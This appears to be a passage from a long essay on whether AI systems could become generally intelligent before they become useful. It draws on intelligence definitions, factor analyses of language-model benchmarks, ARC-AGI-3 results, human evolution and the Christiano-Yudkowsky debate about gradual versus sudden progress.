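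Chollet's measure of intelligence is independent of any task a developer has trained for, but it still depends on what people value, because the evaluator decides how much weight each task gets. When the aim is to measure human-like intelligence, he suggests giving no weight to tasks that are irrelevant to people. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale because he thinks all intelligence, including human intelligence, is specific to some range of tasks. For example, people are poor at multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads, and they are good at finding short routes on a map but bad at finding the longest route between the same points.

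*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday idea of intelligence can be reduced to it.

### Which part of the system does the learning?

Drexler's distinction between learning and competence fits Chollet's definition closely. Chollet separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. A procedure that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system in his sense, and the finished network that plays one game is a skill program. The final test involves only the skill program, so it measures what Drexler calls competence.

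Drexler adds that learning is one more capability, which one piece of software can provide for another. In people, one brain has the experience, learns from it and does the work. With AI, thousands of copies of a program can gather experience, a central process can learn from all of it, and every copy can then download the result. A copy of Ledger in the plumber's office that never learns on its own has a learning speed of zero, but the company that collects errors from ten thousand offices and sends out a better Ledger every month may learn very fast.

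Language models make this distinction less clear, because a finished model, with its internal numbers fixed, can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. A claim about learning speed therefore means little unless it specifies what is learning. A model given twenty examples in its prompt, the same model fine-tuned on twenty thousand, and a developer with a year and a budget could learn at very different speeds.

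### Two systems that change places

Suppose system A scores 90 per cent on a hundred tasks it has practised and 10 per cent on any new task. System B scores 40 per cent on every task at the first attempt. After twenty examples of a new task, B's score on it rises to 80 per cent and A's rises to 12.

By Drexler's distinction between competence and learning ability, A is more competent at the practised tasks and B is the better learner. He gives no way to weigh one against the other, so neither ranks higher overall.

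Under Chollet's definition, B ranks higher if both systems began with the same knowledge, because B gains 2 points per example on the new task and A gains 0.1. But it is hard to check that they did. If B's training text already contained a thousand worked examples of the "new" task, those would count too, and B's 40-point gain would be spread over 1,020 examples. B would then gain about 0.04 points per example, less than A's 0.1.

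For Legg and Hutter's measure, let *w* be the share of the total weight that falls on A's hundred practised tasks. A scores 0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*), which is 0.1 + 0.8*w*. B scores at least 0.4, and more if it learns early enough in each environment to earn extra reward. Without that extra reward, A scores higher only if *w* is above 0.375. B therefore ranks first unless the practised tasks carry that much weight, which they could if they were among the simplest environments or if someone picked a reference machine that made them short to describe.

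| Standard | Comes first | What would change the order |
|---|---|---|
| Competence at the practised tasks | A | Giving B enough training on those tasks |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | B | Finding that B had already seen the "new" tasks |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | B, usually | A weighting that puts over three-eighths on A's tasks |
| What a buyer pays | A, for a practised task | A new task that needs only 80 per cent accuracy |

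A bookkeeper who is right 80 per cent of the time is a liability, so B could come first on both formal definitions and still earn nothing. This is the situation the general-first view describes, and the example shows that it is possible in principle. Whether real systems are like this depends on whether systems that learn one set of tasks quickly also tend to learn others quickly.

### The general factor in people and in language models

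In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even subjects as different as French and telling musical notes apart. He proposed that one general factor, *g*, contributed to performance in every subject, along with an ability specific to that subject.

*Factor analysis*, the statistical method that grew out of this, treats each test score as a sum of one or more hidden quantities, each multiplied by a number called its loading, plus something specific to that test. If *g* is the only thing two tests share, and their loadings on it are 0.8 and 0.7, the correlation between them should be 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation that *g* accounts for, here 64 and 49 per cent. In people, a general factor usually accounts for somewhat under half of the variation across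 a diverse set of tests.

The general intelligence factor describes differences between people but doesn't explain what causes them. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. If researchers tested many people on sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and throwing a basketball, the results would correlate and a general fitness factor would appear. No single organ would be responsible for it, and a very fit person would still be helpless in the deep ocean.

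Researchers have applied the same kind of analysis to language models, treating each model as a test-taker. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) covers 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another. A single factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in scores, far more than in people, and its correlation with model size was 0.49. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) covers 591 models on 12 tests and also reports a strong general factor, plus a narrower one that combined knowledge with reading and writing.

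Burnell and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, using data from 29 models on 27 tasks. Three factors fitted the data better than one. They called these reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, which is the basic job of predicting text. The three factors also related differently to model size and to later training to follow instructions.

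Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied a related method to about a hundred models. The method finds the few combinations of scores that capture most of the variation. The first combination, roughly an average of all the scores, accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together for about 97 per cent. The second was most closely related to reasoning in mathematics and code, and the third to programming.

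These results conflict less than they seem to. The number of factors depends partly on the method, the choice of tests and how much detail the researcher wants. Researchers can describe the same table of correlations as three related abilities or as one general ability with three branches, and psychologists do both with human scores. In all of these studies, a few quantities predict a model's results on many tests, but the studies differ on whether one is enough.

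### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has built a single scale on this regularity. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number per model, using a method that examiners developed to compare pupils who had sat different papers. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = S(*a* × (*C* − *D*)),

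where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* says how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. With *a* at 0.1 and *D* at 140, a model at 150 should score about 73 per cent and a model at 130 about 27 per cent.

Epoch starts with only the scores and estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce them. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Models that never took the same test can still appear on one scale if a chain of other models and tests connects them. This helps when old benchmarks become too easy to be informative, and it lets Epoch track the best score over several years.

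The index can't show that capability is a single dimension, because it is built on that assumption. If a model is excellent at code and poor at reading images, the method gives it a score somewhere in between and treats the differences from that score as error. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) examined the assumption separately and found one dominant general dimension and a smaller second one. Models high on the second were good at carrying out long tasks with tools but relatively weak at mathematics and vision. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models tended to have this profile.

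### Why correlated scores may not mean general ability

A general factor could appear even if every skill in every model came from its own separate training. For example, three developers might have budgets of 1, 10 and 100 million dollars, and each might split its money equally between data for law, chemistry and programming. Suppose also that training in one field doesn't help with another, so each model's score in a field depends only on the money spent on that field. The richest developer would still have the best model in all three fields and the poorest would have the worst, so the scores would correlate almost perfectly. Factor analysis would then find one large general factor that reflected how much each developer had spent.

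The general factor surely reflects, in part, differences in scale among the models tested, which range from small to very large. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models from one developer, the main dimension of performance rises predictably with training compute. A study of human intelligence that tested toddlers and professors together would also find a very large general factor, mostly because of age. Public leaderboards also contain many adapted versions of the same few pretrained models, so a sample of 591 models contains far fewer than 591 independent cases.

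On the other hand, money isn't wholly a rival explanation for the correlations. Much of a developer's budget goes into one pretraining run, which improves the model at law, chemistry and programming. This is what we would expect if the general-first view is right. But the correlations would be the same if the task-by-task view is right and the model learns each subject separately, from the large amount of law, chemistry and code in the training text.

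Ilić and Gignac left the matter open for a similar reason. They said that the common factor might reflect achievement, meaning the knowledge and expertise a model has already acquired, more than intelligence. Separating the two explanations would require experiments that change one thing at a time, either by comparing models with equal budgets but different mixtures of training data or by training a model on one field and testing it on another.

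### ARC-AGI-3 and the trouble with tools

The ARC benchmarks, which began with Chollet's 2019 paper, try to test directly how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, a system enters a series of small game-like environments without instructions. It has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then win. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. There is no commercial demand for skill at these games, and few existing tests come closer to measuring general intelligence apart from useful work.

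People can solve all the environments in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but the paper reports that the best of the leading models scored 0.50 per cent. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent. In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and published two results on the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

The difference came from the *harness*, the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. The foundation got 62.7 per cent with its Standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's model. It got 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing context, the information available to a model at a given moment. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score to compare models, and says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

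Changing the harness therefore cut the shortfall in the score from 37.3 points to 0.1. This may indicate an overhang, in which the model could already learn the games but needed a better way to keep track of what had happened. Learner has much the same trouble with invoices it has already posted. Equally, the harness may contribute to the performance itself, in which case the second score reflects the model and the harness together.

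On Chollet's definition, the answer depends on what the developers knew when they built the harness. If they designed it with games like these in mind, they supplied some of the prior knowledge, and the score overstates how efficiently the system learns. If they built it for long tasks of every kind, it is as much part of the system as memory is part of a person. Testing the harness on unfamiliar tasks that look nothing like these games would help decide which is true. Until then, any measure of Astra's intelligence needs a description of the set-up, because scores from the two set-ups here differed by 37 points.

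The rise from March to September is similarly ambiguous. Chollet wants test tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system. The foundation withholds its test environments, but after March every developer knew what kind of game to expect and could have trained for it. The gain may come partly from general intelligence and partly from competence at exploring small games.

The March result is a problem for the view that general intelligence comes first. Companies were already paying for the leading models to write software when those models scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. If the test measures general intelligence well, a lot of usefulness came before general intelligence. Someone who holds the general-first view could reply that a poor set-up hid an ability the models already had, and Astra's two scores make that reply more plausible.

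### The case against a single scale

Some researchers think the search for one quantity is a mistake. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that even human intelligence isn't general, and that people think it is because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, looks good at chess because other people are worse, but he plays badly compared with programs that are not especially hard to write.

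Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, also argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones. A system with limited resources does better if it devotes them to fewer tasks, and training on conflicting tasks together can make it worse at each. They cite AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, and say that the AI that does this shouldn't also be the one that folds laundry. Even models that look general often send different questions to different specialised parts.

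Goldfeder and colleagues rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over every possible problem. The theorem proves less than they need because, as Chollet notes, it gives equal weight to all possible problems, and the problems that arise in our universe are a special selection. A learner could be good at everything people will ever care about without contradicting it. Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. That is a reasonable objection to the definition as a goal for engineers, but a scale can be used to compare two systems even if no system can reach the top.

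Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk answered the claim about people by distinguishing general from universal intelligence. They said a human brain, given enough time, memory and data, could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both statements can be true, but neither settles the question that matters for the forecast, which is how much of paid human work one system can learn at a reasonable cost.

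Their alternative is surprisingly close to what they attack. A system with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" could learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and could learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure this intelligence by how fast a system picks up new skills. They say their definition is most similar to Chollet's, except that they won't call this intelligence general. A system that learned new skills very fast would be the same as Learner. They also don't specify what makes a task useful or important, so someone would still have to choose the tasks used to measure it.

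Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and that it comes in degrees. Their central objection to a single measure is that there are a great many goals and environments, with no correct way to list and weight them. One reasonable scheme might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally reasonable one would give a very different score. Grasping an object with five fingers, recognising things in a cluttered room and solving word puzzles all take intelligence, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to think that one quantity underlies all three.

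Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and failures in ways that people don't. Chatbots that beat most people at some hard tasks have had trouble with counting. Image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture, can identify objects under a huge range of conditions but fail badly after a change to the image that people can't see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments from 2019 in which the classifiers responded consistently to real features of the images that people don't perceive. They add that optical illusions fool people too, and that nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

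Their argument is strongest when two systems have different strengths, as A and B do, because the weights then decide the order. If one system is better than another at every task, any sensible weighting puts it first, and a new model is often better than its developer's previous one at nearly everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that a single scale throws away a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak, but in the benchmark studies they were strong.

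But those benchmarks are mostly text-based questions and tasks, and none of them tests grasping with a five-fingered hand. Correlations among them therefore can't show that a model will be good at everything a plumbing firm needs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point about IQ tests, arguing that a high score need not correlate with the same things in a machine as it does in people.

The general-first view could be true even if Learner's intelligence can't be expressed as a single number such as 3.56. The view requires only that whatever makes Learner quick at payroll also makes it quick at planning routes and writing bids, which could be true of a system with several distinct abilities and some glaring weaknesses. The evidence has to come from many unfamiliar tasks, with a record of how much help the system needed on each. One result, such as posting an invoice twice or winning a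 made-up card game, isn't enough to show whether Learner has general intelligence.

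## Does human evolution show that intelligence can come before usefulness?

Humans have long done tasks their brains did not evolve to do. Those brains evolved in people who hunted, gathered plants and quarrelled with their neighbours, and people now use much the same brains to keep accounts, fly aircraft and prove theorems, none of which chimpanzees do. In a 2018 essay, Christiano asked for the best historical examples of the sudden advances some forecasters expect, and Yudkowsky listed humans and chimpanzees twice.

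The argument goes like this:

1. Chimpanzee and human brains have much the same design, because the two lines separated only about six million years ago.
2. Human achievements are vastly greater.
3. The difference came from a small change that made human thinking more general.
4. A small change in an AI design could therefore make it vastly more useful.

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that the brains are alike and the achievements are large. They disagree about what changed and whether engineers should expect anything similar.

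### Selection for something else

Christiano, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, answers that evolution was not selecting for the things people now find useful. Chimpanzees do well by finding food and handling other chimpanzees, while making technology, doing science and passing on knowledge hardly affect how many offspring they leave. There may be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at all three, but selection would not have favoured those changes.

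He adds that evolution can't select for a skill based on its future value to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain very little from teaching the next generation, even though a group that accumulates knowledge gains enormously. Once circumstances change and a skill becomes useful, selection for it can begin quickly.

Christiano argues more generally that a selection process changes the quantity it selects for smoothly, while other quantities can change abruptly. Suppose Ledger's developers judge each version only by how accurately it posts invoices. Accuracy will rise gradually, from 97 to 98 to 98.5 per cent. The letters it drafts to late payers might get twice as good in one release and worse in the next, because nobody was checking them. Developers select AI systems for usefulness, so Christiano expects usefulness to change smoothly.

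AI Impacts infers that if Christiano is right, selecting for human-like success could produce an agent with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was humanlike but somewhat less capable. The fossil species *Homo floresiensis* gives this a little support. It stood about a metre tall and had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, yet archaeologists have found stone tools with its bones. It may well have descended from a species with a larger brain, though, in which case it shows only that a humanlike brain can shrink after it has evolved.

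### "Because they're not general"

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued instead that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they are not general. Building the first nuclear power plant took physics, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which our ancestors had faced. Natural selection could not have trained a creature on each subject separately before any nuclear plant existed. People built one with brains that evolution had selected for chipping flint axes, making water pouches and outwitting one another.

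He then argues that natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many of them. If humans became capable in so many fields at once, some fairly small addition to an ape must be enough to produce all of those abilities. That would be a fact about which minds are possible, regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

Yudkowsky concedes that the curve should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for generality, since evolution was not selecting either species for it. He thought GPT-3 already had a wide but shallow generality, unlike that of any animal at a comparable stage. He also allows that some other kind of design might improve along the gradual path Christiano describes. But he rejects treating that path as the default, because the one example we have went differently.

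So his argument supports the claim that very general designs exist and that one of them can be reached from an ape by a short route. For AI to jump suddenly, developers would also have to reach such a design before less general ones had found many customers. We can't infer from human ancestry whether they will, because developers aren't starting from an ape.

Christiano has to assume that intermediate designs exist and are useful. Yudkowsky objects that we don't see apes driving cars with only ten times a human's accident rate. That is awkward for Christiano, but comparing living species makes the change look more abrupt than it was, because *Homo erectus* and the other intermediate species are extinct. If a few of them had survived and could do some human things badly, the change would look much more gradual.

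Christiano also has to assume that developers won't overlook what evolution overlooked. Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, doubts this. He suspects that nobody would have predicted huge benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it. AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Ngo gave a 50 per cent chance that some simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. If Christiano needs both claims to be true, and they are independent, the chance of that is about 15 per cent, though Ngo said he found it very difficult to give either claim a precise meaning.

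A commenter replied, in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, that the second question matters less than Ngo thinks because the target of selection is what counts. The commenter argued that even a process as dumb as evolution would produce continuous progress if it kept selecting AI systems for usefulness. This reply seems right about the neural network example, but it is weaker against another of Ngo's worries, that developers may be unable to train for usefulness directly. They might instead train on whatever difficult tasks are easiest to score and hope the skills carry over. They would then no longer be selecting for usefulness, which would put them in something like evolution's position.

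### Was it brains or culture?

A rival explanation attributes most of the difference to what people learn from each other. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that individual humans aren't clever enough to work out alone how to survive in most of the places people live. They rely on techniques that earlier generations improved gradually, and often copy them without knowing why they work. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior and died in a region where Aboriginal people lived well. They had been eating nardoo, a local fern, without fully following the local method of preparing it, which removes a harmful substance.

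A comment in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* makes the same point with a thought experiment. A human raised by chimpanzees, if that worked, would have far less influence over the world despite having a human brain. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the gap in understanding and technology "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". A species can go only once from having no cumulative culture to having some.

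If that is what happened, there is less reason to expect AI to repeat it. A language model learns from a vast amount of human culture in pretraining, so it won't later gain access to what everyone else has learned for the first time. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* likewise argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. One plausible reason is that most of what an ape learns is lost when it dies, so before language, improvement had to come mainly through genes. AI developers, by contrast, can copy a trained model and continue from there.

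But the cultural explanation still needs the small change in the brain, though in a different role. Something changed so that human children absorb language and chimpanzees don't. Ngo points out that even parrots, which can form words, don't have the beginnings of a language.

Ngo considers three explanations for why other species lack advanced culture. He gives a 40 per cent probability to the idea that culture isn't much use to a species until its other mental and social skills are good enough, and 15 per cent to the idea that culture is too complex for these species to acquire. Either explanation would favour a rapid change in AI. He gives the remaining 45 per cent to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that evolution wasn't directly selecting for cultural skills.

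Steady improvement in how accurately people copy skills could make culture suddenly useful. Suppose each learner in a chain copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The number of people who have the skill, counting its inventor, averages 1/(1 − *p*). That is 10 people at 90 per cent, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. As copying improved, inventions would last longer and longer, until people could improve them faster than they lost them. Usefulness could then rise sharply even though nobody had become much better at thinking.

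### Toddlers against apes

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should do better than apes on every kind of task. If evolution gave humans special skills for learning from others, children should do better mainly on social tasks. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia.

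Each participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. In the physical tasks, they had to follow a hidden reward as cups changed places, pick the larger of two quantities, or use a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, they watched someone open a tube and then tried it themselves, followed a person's gaze, or worked out what someone was trying and failing to do. The children had been talking for about a year and were years away from school.

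| Average score, per cent correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children got about twice as many of the social tasks right. The widest gap by far was in learning by watching. In the one task that required using a stick, 74 per cent of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23 per cent of the children. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved specialised skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills later let children learn everything else.

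This counts against the idea that evolution improved every mental ability together. It counts less against Yudkowsky, partly because the distinctive human ability may still be fairly general. The children were also better at the three causality tasks that didn't involve handling a tool, such as working out that a rattling cup must contain the food. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the distinctive ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

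The tests also measured what the participants could do at one age, and barely measured how fast they could learn new things except by imitation. A two-and-a-half-year-old child who scores the same as a ten-year-old chimpanzee (the chimpanzees' average age in the study) may still be learning much faster.

Herrmann and colleagues cite studies in which dogs did worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Dogs have not developed technology, so being good with people can't be the whole explanation.

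The tests may also miss some differences between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, whose ancestors split from ours more than 24 million years ago. Chimpanzees did better than the macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use, and on none of the social tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also do about as well as apes. Apes, monkeys and ravens may really be that close in ability, or the tests, which Schmitt and colleagues note were meant to pick out human skills, may not be sensitive enough to separate them. If the tests are not sensitive enough, the tie between children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks is less impressive than it looks.

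### Three hundred thousand years with little to show

The chimpanzee is a poor stand-in for Learner. On Yudkowsky's account, it is useless because it lacks general intelligence. A human who lived before farming would be a much better example of intelligence without usefulness.

People anatomically like us lived some 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and industry a few centuries ago. If those early people could think as we do, humans had the intelligence to build aircraft for about 300,000 years before they built any.

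That would be a very long background gain. How much of it is real depends on whether these people could think as we do. Skulls don't show this, and the earliest ones have a longer, lower braincase than ours, so the brain may have gone on changing in ways that mattered. These people also weren't useless by their own standards, since they had settled every continent except Antarctica by the time farming began.

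Several changes probably helped humans make use of the intelligence they already had. Farming began independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that the climate had been part of the obstacle. Denser populations had more people to invent things and remember them. Writing then preserved knowledge that would otherwise have been lost when people died.

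Early humans are the best evidence that a mind can be generally intelligent for ages without much to show for it, and good evidence that intelligence isn't enough to make a mind useful. They lacked a stock of knowledge that took roughly 12,000 generations to build up. The term "overhang" doesn't quite fit this delay, because it implies that a small addition would have been enough to end it. Hanson could fairly claim this history for his own side, since for most of it the architecture of the brain hardly changed and the usefulness came from accumulated content.

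An AI system with the general intelligence of an early human would have humanity's accumulated knowledge from the start. The commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* remarks that language models already absorb far more knowledge than a human can. The long delay before human intelligence became useful is therefore no reason to expect a long delay in AI.

The two sides also judge this history on different timescales. Yudkowsky notes that people took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI. That is a very short time in evolutionary terms, and he translates it into a gap of a month, or even an hour, between AI that is mediocre at improving itself and AI that is great at it. Ten thousand years is one six-hundredth of the time since our line split from the chimpanzees', and the same fraction of fifty years of AI research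 is a month. In cultural terms, though, 10,000 years is a long time, in which 400 generations of people each added a little.

Christiano prefers that second clock. He said we should expect culture to overtake genetic evolution when it becomes equally fast, and not expect it to become infinitely fast. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory culture had overtaken genetic evolution. Christiano didn't give a date, and probably no one could.

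### Bigger brains, and one exceptional one

Human brains are about three times the size of other great apes' brains. If size is the main difference between us and them, then more hardware should make AI systems disproportionately better, and developers routinely triple their hardware. AI Impacts calls this the brain scaling argument and finds it weak. If extra hardware brought such large returns, developers would have been buying it all along, and would already be using huge amounts by the time they got near the human level. A jump in ability would require those returns to become available suddenly.

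Brain size is also an unreliable guide to intelligence. An elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, but most of them are in the cerebellum, which plays a large part in controlling movement.

Brain size explains even less when we compare people with each other. A reader of Christiano's essay brought up John von Neumann, who did major work in mathematics, quantum physics, game theory and computer design. An average person has a brain of roughly the same size but is far worse at inventing technology. Six million years of separate evolution can't explain this gap, and perhaps a small difference in the brain made a vast difference in output.

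Christiano answered that his argument still applies but is somewhat weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability than it did chimpanzees. He then tried a comparison with running. Finishing times in one half-marathon had a standard deviation of more than 10 per cent, so he likened the step from an ordinary person to von Neumann, which he put at about four standard deviations, to making a car go 50 per cent faster. Each gain of that size in the land speed record had taken about eight years. If information technology improves ten times as fast, AI would make the same step in about ten months. He admitted that this was quicker than he'd expected and seemed to undermine his own point, and he wasn't sure what to make of the analogy.

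Even ten months would leave time for the weaker system to be useful, because the average person is useful. The plumbing firm would hire one to do its books. At no point in the human range is intelligence high and usefulness zero, at least for someone who grew up with schools and a language. That fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's, although von Neumann's success in so many fields is what we'd expect if much of ability is general.

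### How much can one case bear?

Humans can master fields their ancestors never encountered, yet they lived for a very long time without farms or factories. This one example is enough to show that intelligence can come before usefulness, but it is much harder to estimate from it how likely that is.

Christiano argues that the human leap in intelligence could have come from a change in what evolution was selecting for. The more plausible that explanation was beforehand, the less the difference between humans and chimpanzees supports the view that intelligence by its nature arrives in a leap. Suppose someone starts out 20 per cent confident in that view, and that if it is true, a leap like the human one was certain. Suppose also that if intelligence is an ordinary technology, a change in selection had a 50 per cent chance of producing the same leap. Seeing the leap should then raise the person's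 confidence from 20 to 33 per cent. If the chance was only 5 per cent, confidence should rise to 83 per cent.

Yudkowsky thinks such stories rarely deserve a high starting probability when they are used to explain away an awkward case. His suspicion is reasonable, but we have no sample of other planets on which to check it. Human evolution is also a selected case, since nobody would be discussing it if it had never produced people. A step that almost never happens may still happen quickly on the rare planet where it happens at all, so the speed of human evolution is weak evidence of how easy such minds are to find.

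Comparing human evolution with other evolutionary leaps would help. Ngo suggests that the origin of multicellular life may be one such leap, and so may the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appear in the fossil record. He also considered invasive species and runaway sexual selection, which produces features like the peacock's tail, but thought these were better described as changes in the objective than as a species quickly getting much fitter in a given environment. But Christiano thinks the objective changed for our ancestors too, and both invasive species and peacocks' tails can be explained without any special fact about intelligence.

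## Would developers who want useful systems build one that is intelligent but not yet useful?

Evolution was not trying to make apes useful, but most AI developers are trying to make useful software. Christiano rests much of his case for steady progress on that difference. His argument combines four claims:

1. Developers try to make their systems useful.
2. When many people work hard to improve something, it usually improves steadily.
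3. A slightly worse version of a system is easier to build than the system itself, so somebody builds the worse version first.
4. The slightly worse version is already almost as useful.

If all four are true, anyone who goes from a worthless system to one that transforms the world must build many systems that sell along the way. Learner would also be an odd thing to build, because its developers would have noticed that no plumber wanted it and fixed its record-keeping before working on made-up languages.

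The claim that a worse version comes first is close to true by definition, since every project is unfinished at some point, but it leaves open how long the worse version exists, which could be years or hours. The other three claims are empirical. Whether developers pursue usefulness depends on who pays them. The claim that sustained effort brings steady improvement generalises from other technologies. Whether a slightly worse system is almost as useful varies between technologies, and Yudkowsky aims most of his criticism at this claim.

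Christiano applies the same reasoning to generality. He thinks that if the ability to learn anything is very valuable, designers will want it as early as possible and will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. The first general systems would then be feeble. This differs from the easy picture of early AI as a person with a handicap that shrinks until, one day, the system can learn anything.

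Yudkowsky found this plausible but didn't think it would give the world years of warning. Once a weak general system looked exciting, somebody could give it a hundred times more computing power, and he saw no reason it should then take five years to become powerful.

### A gun worth a hundred times more

AI Impacts argues that value should rise more smoothly than technical performance. Suppose today's guns fire at 100 metres a second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 is worth a hundred times as much as one that fires at just under 500. Below that threshold, extra speed helps only slightly. Gun makers who know about the threshold will spend heavily to reach it, even if the fast gun costs almost a hundred times as much to produce.

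Suppose the old gun is worth $100 and costs $90 to make, while the new one is worth $10,000 and costs $9,000. Speed has increased fivefold in one step, but each dollar of production cost still buys about $1.11 worth of gun.

AI Impacts says this argument is theoretical and that it doesn't know how well the facts support it. Nuclear weapons seem to fit the argument, because they were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in destruction per dollar.

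Software fits less well, since nearly all of its cost comes before the first sale. If a developer spends $1 billion on the last skill Ledger needs, and a million firms then save $30,000 each, the total saving is $30 billion, or 30 times the development cost. AI Impacts could reply that developers would have spent far more to build the skill years earlier with clumsier methods. They probably would have, but only if they had foreseen the saving.

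The gun example is also compatible with a sudden jump in ability. It implies only that value for money should change fairly smoothly, so someone who accepts it could still expect a very expensive AI system to be far more intelligent than the one before.

### Does 95 per cent of the design give 95 per cent of the effect?

In 2021 Yudkowsky compared AI to the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, which physicists assembled in a Chicago squash court in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction grows or dies out depending on the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the generation before. After 10,000 generations, a ratio of 0.999 leaves fewer than one neutron in 20,000, while a ratio of 1.001 multiplies the original number by about 22,000. An hour before it started, the Chicago reactor was almost the same object but did almost nothing.

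He is right that a nearly complete design can have hardly any of the effect of a complete one. But the completed reactor wasn't much use as a power source either. It produced about half a watt on its first day, and no reactor supplied a public electricity grid until 1954. The atomic bomb came much sooner, in 1945, after the American government had spent about $2 billion without needing to make a profit.

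His example of the Wright brothers has a similar history. Their earlier machines did not fly under power, so the ability appeared suddenly in 1903, when the Flyer covered 37 metres in 12 seconds. That flight was too short to be of commercial use. By 1905 the brothers could fly almost 40 kilometres, and in 1909 they sold an aeroplane to the United States Army. In both cases a new ability appeared suddenly and took years to become useful, which is roughly what Christiano would predict.

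The two men disagreed in much the same way about Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had just released. Yudkowsky thought the next-best coding assistant had not been useful, so he saw Codex as a sharp change. Christiano answered that Codex wasn't useful yet either. He expected bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, which would greatly speed up programming well before anything drastic happened.

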